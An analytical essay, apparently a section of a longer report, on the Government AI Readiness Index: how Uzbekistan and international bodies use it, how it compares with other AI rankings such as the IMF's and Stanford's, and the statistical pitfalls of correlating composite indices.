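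Uzbekistan's documents show that the government made its rank in the Government AI Readiness Index an official objective, assigned institutions to improve it and worked with the index's publisher while doing so, but not that the index led Uzbekistan to write a strategy. The resolution traces the strategy to a domestic decree of August 2024, which followed a public dialogue between the president and entrepreneurs. The index may have influenced the strategy's contents, and it certainly supplied one of the targets, but the government might well have adopted most of the rest without it.

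The spread of AI strategies elsewhere is just as hard to attribute to the index. Iida and colleagues report that 29 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have a strategy in place or in development. The African Union endorsed a continental strategy in the same period, and Kenya's national strategy refers to the African Union's as a framework. Governments have also had to respond to the arrival of ChatGPT and to their neighbours' plans.

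The index's 2019 expansion, which ranked about 160 governments for the first time, could be used to test whether being ranked changes policy. If it does, governments with embarrassing results should have acted faster on AI afterwards than similar governments with better results. Researchers would need to account for low-ranked countries also having the most left to do, and to look at budgets and working services as well as the dates on strategies.

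## How international bodies and researchers use the index

In the introduction to the 2025 report, Iida and colleagues write that international organisations and platforms, "including UNESCO and the G20", continue to use the index as "a key benchmark" of AI progress. The passage cites no document for either body, and the G20's own guide to measuring AI readiness gives the claim little support.

Brazil's government and UNESCO prepared the G20's *Toolkit for Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Capacity Assessment* (2024) during Brazil's presidency of the group. The toolkit consists mainly of a questionnaire that builds on UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which assesses how prepared a country is to develop and use AI ethically. Seventeen G20 members and seven guest countries answered the questionnaire, and the toolkit also includes statistics from the International Telecommunication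 Union, the OECD, the World Bank and others.

The index appears only once in the toolkit, as an entry for the 2023 edition in the list of references. No chart uses its scores, and the text never discusses them. The G20 also states that the toolkit does not aim to rank or benchmark countries, and the footnote to that sentence names a different ranking, the Global Index on Responsible AI. Because UNESCO co-wrote the toolkit, it bears on both halves of Oxford Insights' claim, but it is weak evidence for either.

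The toolkit and the index both use the UN's survey of online government services, figures from the International Telecommunication Union and counts of contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The G20 took these data from the organisations that collect or compile them, so it didn't need a combined total.

The index's best-known indicator, whether a country has a national AI strategy, would also have been of little use to the G20, because fifteen of the seventeen members reported having one and the other two were writing one. Members' answers to the questionnaire differed more on other policies: thirteen had a law or policy to reduce the digital gender gap, but only seven had one for the gap between rich and poor or between town and country. The questionnaire also has a weakness, because the answers come from the governments being assessed.

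### Bodies with their own measures

UNESCO and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) assess countries one at a time. For UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, a consultancy applied the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) with the help of Chile's science ministry and drafted the findings. India's assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). Such reports may quote a country's rank in the Government AI Readiness Index as background, but they base their findings on the RAM.

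UNDP developed a similar instrument, the AI Landscape Assessment, with UNESCO. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 of these assessments without ranking countries or adding up their scores. It argues that readiness means something different once a government is using AI. By then, officials need to know which contracts, suppliers and infrastructure choices are limiting what they can do next, which a total out of 100 doesn't show.

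Several other bodies have built their own indices to compare countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes an AI Preparedness Index covering 174 countries, which measures digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation, and regulation. In Latin America, the UN regional commission ECLAC and Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence publish an index of 19 countries with more than 100 sub-indicators. It is now in its third edition (ECLAC, 2025).

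UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, scores countries on their readiness for advanced technologies in general. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* warns that differences in rank may not reflect differences in capacity, and that scores are a better guide. The same advice applies to Oxford Insights' index, where a fifth of a point separates 10th place from 12th.

The World Bank's most visible connection to the index is Yolanda Martinez, who manages the bank's digital development work in Latin America and the Caribbean and sits on the advisory council for the 2025 edition. Her role gives the index's makers advice from someone who works with governments, but it is not evidence that the bank uses the ranking in its lending. The index also uses the World Bank's governance indicators.

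The G20 and the International Science Council cite the index only in passing, and the Council gave the wrong rank for Egypt. But the Inter-American Development Bank has published a comparison that uses the index as data. There is no sign that any of these bodies has based a loan or a policy recommendation on a country's rank.

### The index as a variable

Researchers can treat the index as a measure of national capacity and test which factors are associated with a high score. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) estimates how scores vary with income per person and with whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean. The results imply that a country with twice the income per person of another scores about 4.9 points higher. At the same level of income, countries in Latin America and the Caribbean score nine points lower than others. Income and region together account for 39%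 of the variation in scores.

Levy Yeyati argues that much of the region's low standing comes from poor measurement. Uruguay, for example, has strong digital public services, and international datasets often miss policies documented only in Spanish or Portuguese. The estimate can't separate such omissions from real weakness. But the IMF's index, which relies on broad economic and institutional data, also puts the region 6.4 points lower at the same income, so overlooked AI policies are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Levy Yeyati also accepts that the region is falling behind.

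Hankins and colleagues generally filled gaps in the data with averages for the same region and income group. This creates a further problem for this test, because any finding that scores depend on region and income partly reflects how the gaps were filled.

When researchers compare the index with something it already contains, the result is partly circular. For example, a study might report that countries with better online services are readier for AI. Some of that relationship is built in, because the index score includes the UN's survey of online services.

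The size of the effect depends on how much of the total the shared measurement makes up. Statisticians describe how closely two sets of scores move together with a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. If an index averages n unrelated measurements that vary equally, its correlation with each of them is:

correlation = 1 / √n

The 2019 edition averaged 11 indicators equally, so each would correlate at about 0.30 with the total even if the indicators were unrelated to one another. The 2023 edition averaged three pillars, so the corresponding figure for each pillar is 0.58. Many social scientists would consider a correlation of 0.58 strong, but here averaging alone would produce it, so it would not show that the pillars are related.

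Researchers can avoid most of this by removing the overlapping indicators and recalculating the score, or by using only the component that interests them. Oxford Insights' downloadable dataset helps. Researchers would have to identify and leave out the estimated values separately.

### Ready but not responsible

*Ready but irresponsible?* (Nzobonimpa and Savard, 2023) examines why countries that are ready for AI do not always use it accountably. It uses fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which scores each country from 0 to 1 on how fully it belongs to categories such as "ready for AI", then looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome.

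An invented example shows how the method tests whether readiness is enough for responsible use. Three countries have memberships of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 in the "ready" category, and 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 in the "responsible" one. The test takes the lower of each country's two figures, adds these up and divides by the total for readiness:

consistency = (0.8 + 0.3 + 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.70

Researchers usually want a result of about 0.8 or more before they treat a condition as sufficient. The second country, which is ready but not responsible, lowers the result below that level.

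Nzobonimpa and Savard conclude that progress in AI is not enough, even in some of the most advanced democracies, and that governments also need to respect privacy, transparency, inclusion and accountability. Readers therefore can't take a high rank as a sign of good conduct, but this conclusion doesn't mean that the index measures readiness badly.

Oxford Insights had drawn a similar distinction in 2020, when it published a separate sub-index of responsible AI use for 34 countries, built on the same four principles. Circularity is a risk here too, because a measure that defines responsibility by those principles will inevitably show that they matter.

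### How far AI rankings agree

The broadest criticism of readiness rankings is that they contradict one another. Levy Yeyati compared the overall scores of five: Oxford Insights' index, the IMF's, the OECD's measure of digital development, Stanford University's AI Vibrancy Tool and a ranking by the British news organisation Tortoise Media. The average correlation across the ten possible pairs was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 when he added two indexes of AI governance, the Global Index on Responsible AI and the AGILE Index.

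He reports these correlations as 47% and 33%, which makes them easy to misread as rates of agreement. A correlation of 0.47 means that one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in another, and 0.33 means about 11%. If scores followed a bell curve, two indexes would put a random pair of countries in the same order about 66% of the time at a correlation of 0.47, and about 61% of the time at 0.33. That is poor, but better than the coin toss to which he compares the weakest agreement.

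The averages also hide large differences between pairs of indexes. The correlation is 0.93 between Oxford Insights' index and the IMF's, and 0.88 between Stanford's and Tortoise's. The other eight pairs average only 0.36, and the correlation between Tortoise's index and the OECD's is 0.05.

| Index | Countries covered | China | Estonia | India | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
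| Oxford Insights | 183 | 23 | 21 | 45 | 5 | 1 |
| IMF | 174 | 29 | 5 | 65 | 12 | 3 |
| OECD | 44 | 11 | 2 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Tortoise | 83 | 2 | 32 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Stanford | 36 | 2 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Responsible AI | 138 | 32 | 6 | 25 | 4 | 5 |
| AGILE | 40 | 1 | not covered | 34 | 5 | 2 |

China and India get their best ranks from Stanford and Tortoise, probably because large countries have more research and business activity. Estonia does better in rankings where a small, well-run state can earn full credit. A government could therefore call itself a leader or a laggard depending on which ranking it chose. Estonia, for example, is 2nd in the OECD's ranking and 32nd in Stanford's.

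Some of the disagreement comes from which countries each index covers. Stanford covers only 36, most of them fairly advanced in AI, so their scores are closer together and small differences in method can reorder them. The IMF and Oxford Insights cover nearly the whole world, and the gap between rich and poor countries makes almost any two sensible measures agree. The correlations between parts of Oxford Insights' index and the closest parts of the others broadly fit this explanation.

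| Part of Oxford Insights' index | IMF (174 countries) | Tortoise (83) | OECD (44) | Stanford (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Human capital | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Innovation capacity | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Agreement is highest with the IMF and lowest with Stanford in every row. Different definitions could produce the same pattern, so a fair test would require recalculating every correlation using only the countries that all the indexes cover.

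The working paper also contains errors that make its exact figures less reliable. It dates Oxford Insights' scores to 2023, but they seem to come from the 2024 edition, in which China was 23rd. A note to one chart lists 58 Latin American and Caribbean countries and 306 others in the same index, together about twice as many as the index covers. Levy Yeyati estimates a Latin American effect for Stanford's tool, although he says it includes no Latin American country. If the duplicated entries went into his other estimates, those results will look more certain than they are.

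The Inter-American Development Bank published a peer-reviewed version, *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), which keeps the range of 33% to 47%. The working paper says rankings drive countries to "invest for the index" by publishing strategies or opening showcase institutions, but the later version says only that they "might" encourage this. The change is sensible because the evidence is thin. The working paper mentions Latin American governments that published strategies in English to be noticed by the compilers of indexes such as Oxford Insights', but calls this anecdotal.

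### What the makers can say in reply

Oxford Insights could fairly answer that indexes should differ when they measure different things. The OECD's measure is not specific to AI, so its lack of any relationship with Tortoise's ranking of AI industries does not discredit either one. The editions available to Levy Yeyati assessed whether a government could use AI in public services, and there is no reason to expect their results to match a count of research papers.

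Measures with similar names still give noticeably different results. Six of the indexes have a component for innovation or research, and the average correlation between these components is only 0.58. Oxford Insights' component has a higher average correlation with the other five, at 0.70.

Oxford Insights' index has a correlation of 0.93 with the IMF's, which is surprisingly high for two indexes with different aims. The IMF's is meant to show how well a country could adapt to the disruption AI brings, while Oxford Insights' was meant to show how well its government could use AI. National wealth probably explains much of the correlation, and the two indexes also draw on some of the same organisations for data. A good result in one therefore only weakly confirms a good result in the other.

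Even this level of agreement leaves individual ranks uncertain. Estonia is 16 places higher in the IMF's index than in Oxford Insights', and India is 20 places lower. A single index is fairly good evidence that a country near the top is better prepared than one near the bottom, but it is not a reliable basis for choosing between two countries in the middle.

The 2025 edition addresses some of the criticism by adding separate pillars for Governance and Resilience, which together make up a quarter of the total score. Iida and colleagues say their measures now consider whether governments uphold people's rights and freedoms. They also accept that countries can become ready by different routes, such as binding laws or voluntary guidelines, although the index still scores every country on the same 69 indicators with the same weights.

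The new pillars do not remove the gap that Nzobonimpa and Savard identified. Because the index adds up its pillar scores, a government can offset weak safeguards with strong infrastructure, and one with no points for Governance or Resilience could still score 75. A high Governance score may not indicate accountability either. China and Uzbekistan both score well in that pillar, but their scores reflect their written rules more than their citizens' ability to challenge a government's use of AI.

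Critics of the index still rely on it. Levy Yeyati proposes a flexible assessment in which countries choose their own priorities, alongside a new composite index for comparing them. The composite would take its measures of governance, infrastructure and skills partly from Oxford Insights, so it would have some of the problems he describes.
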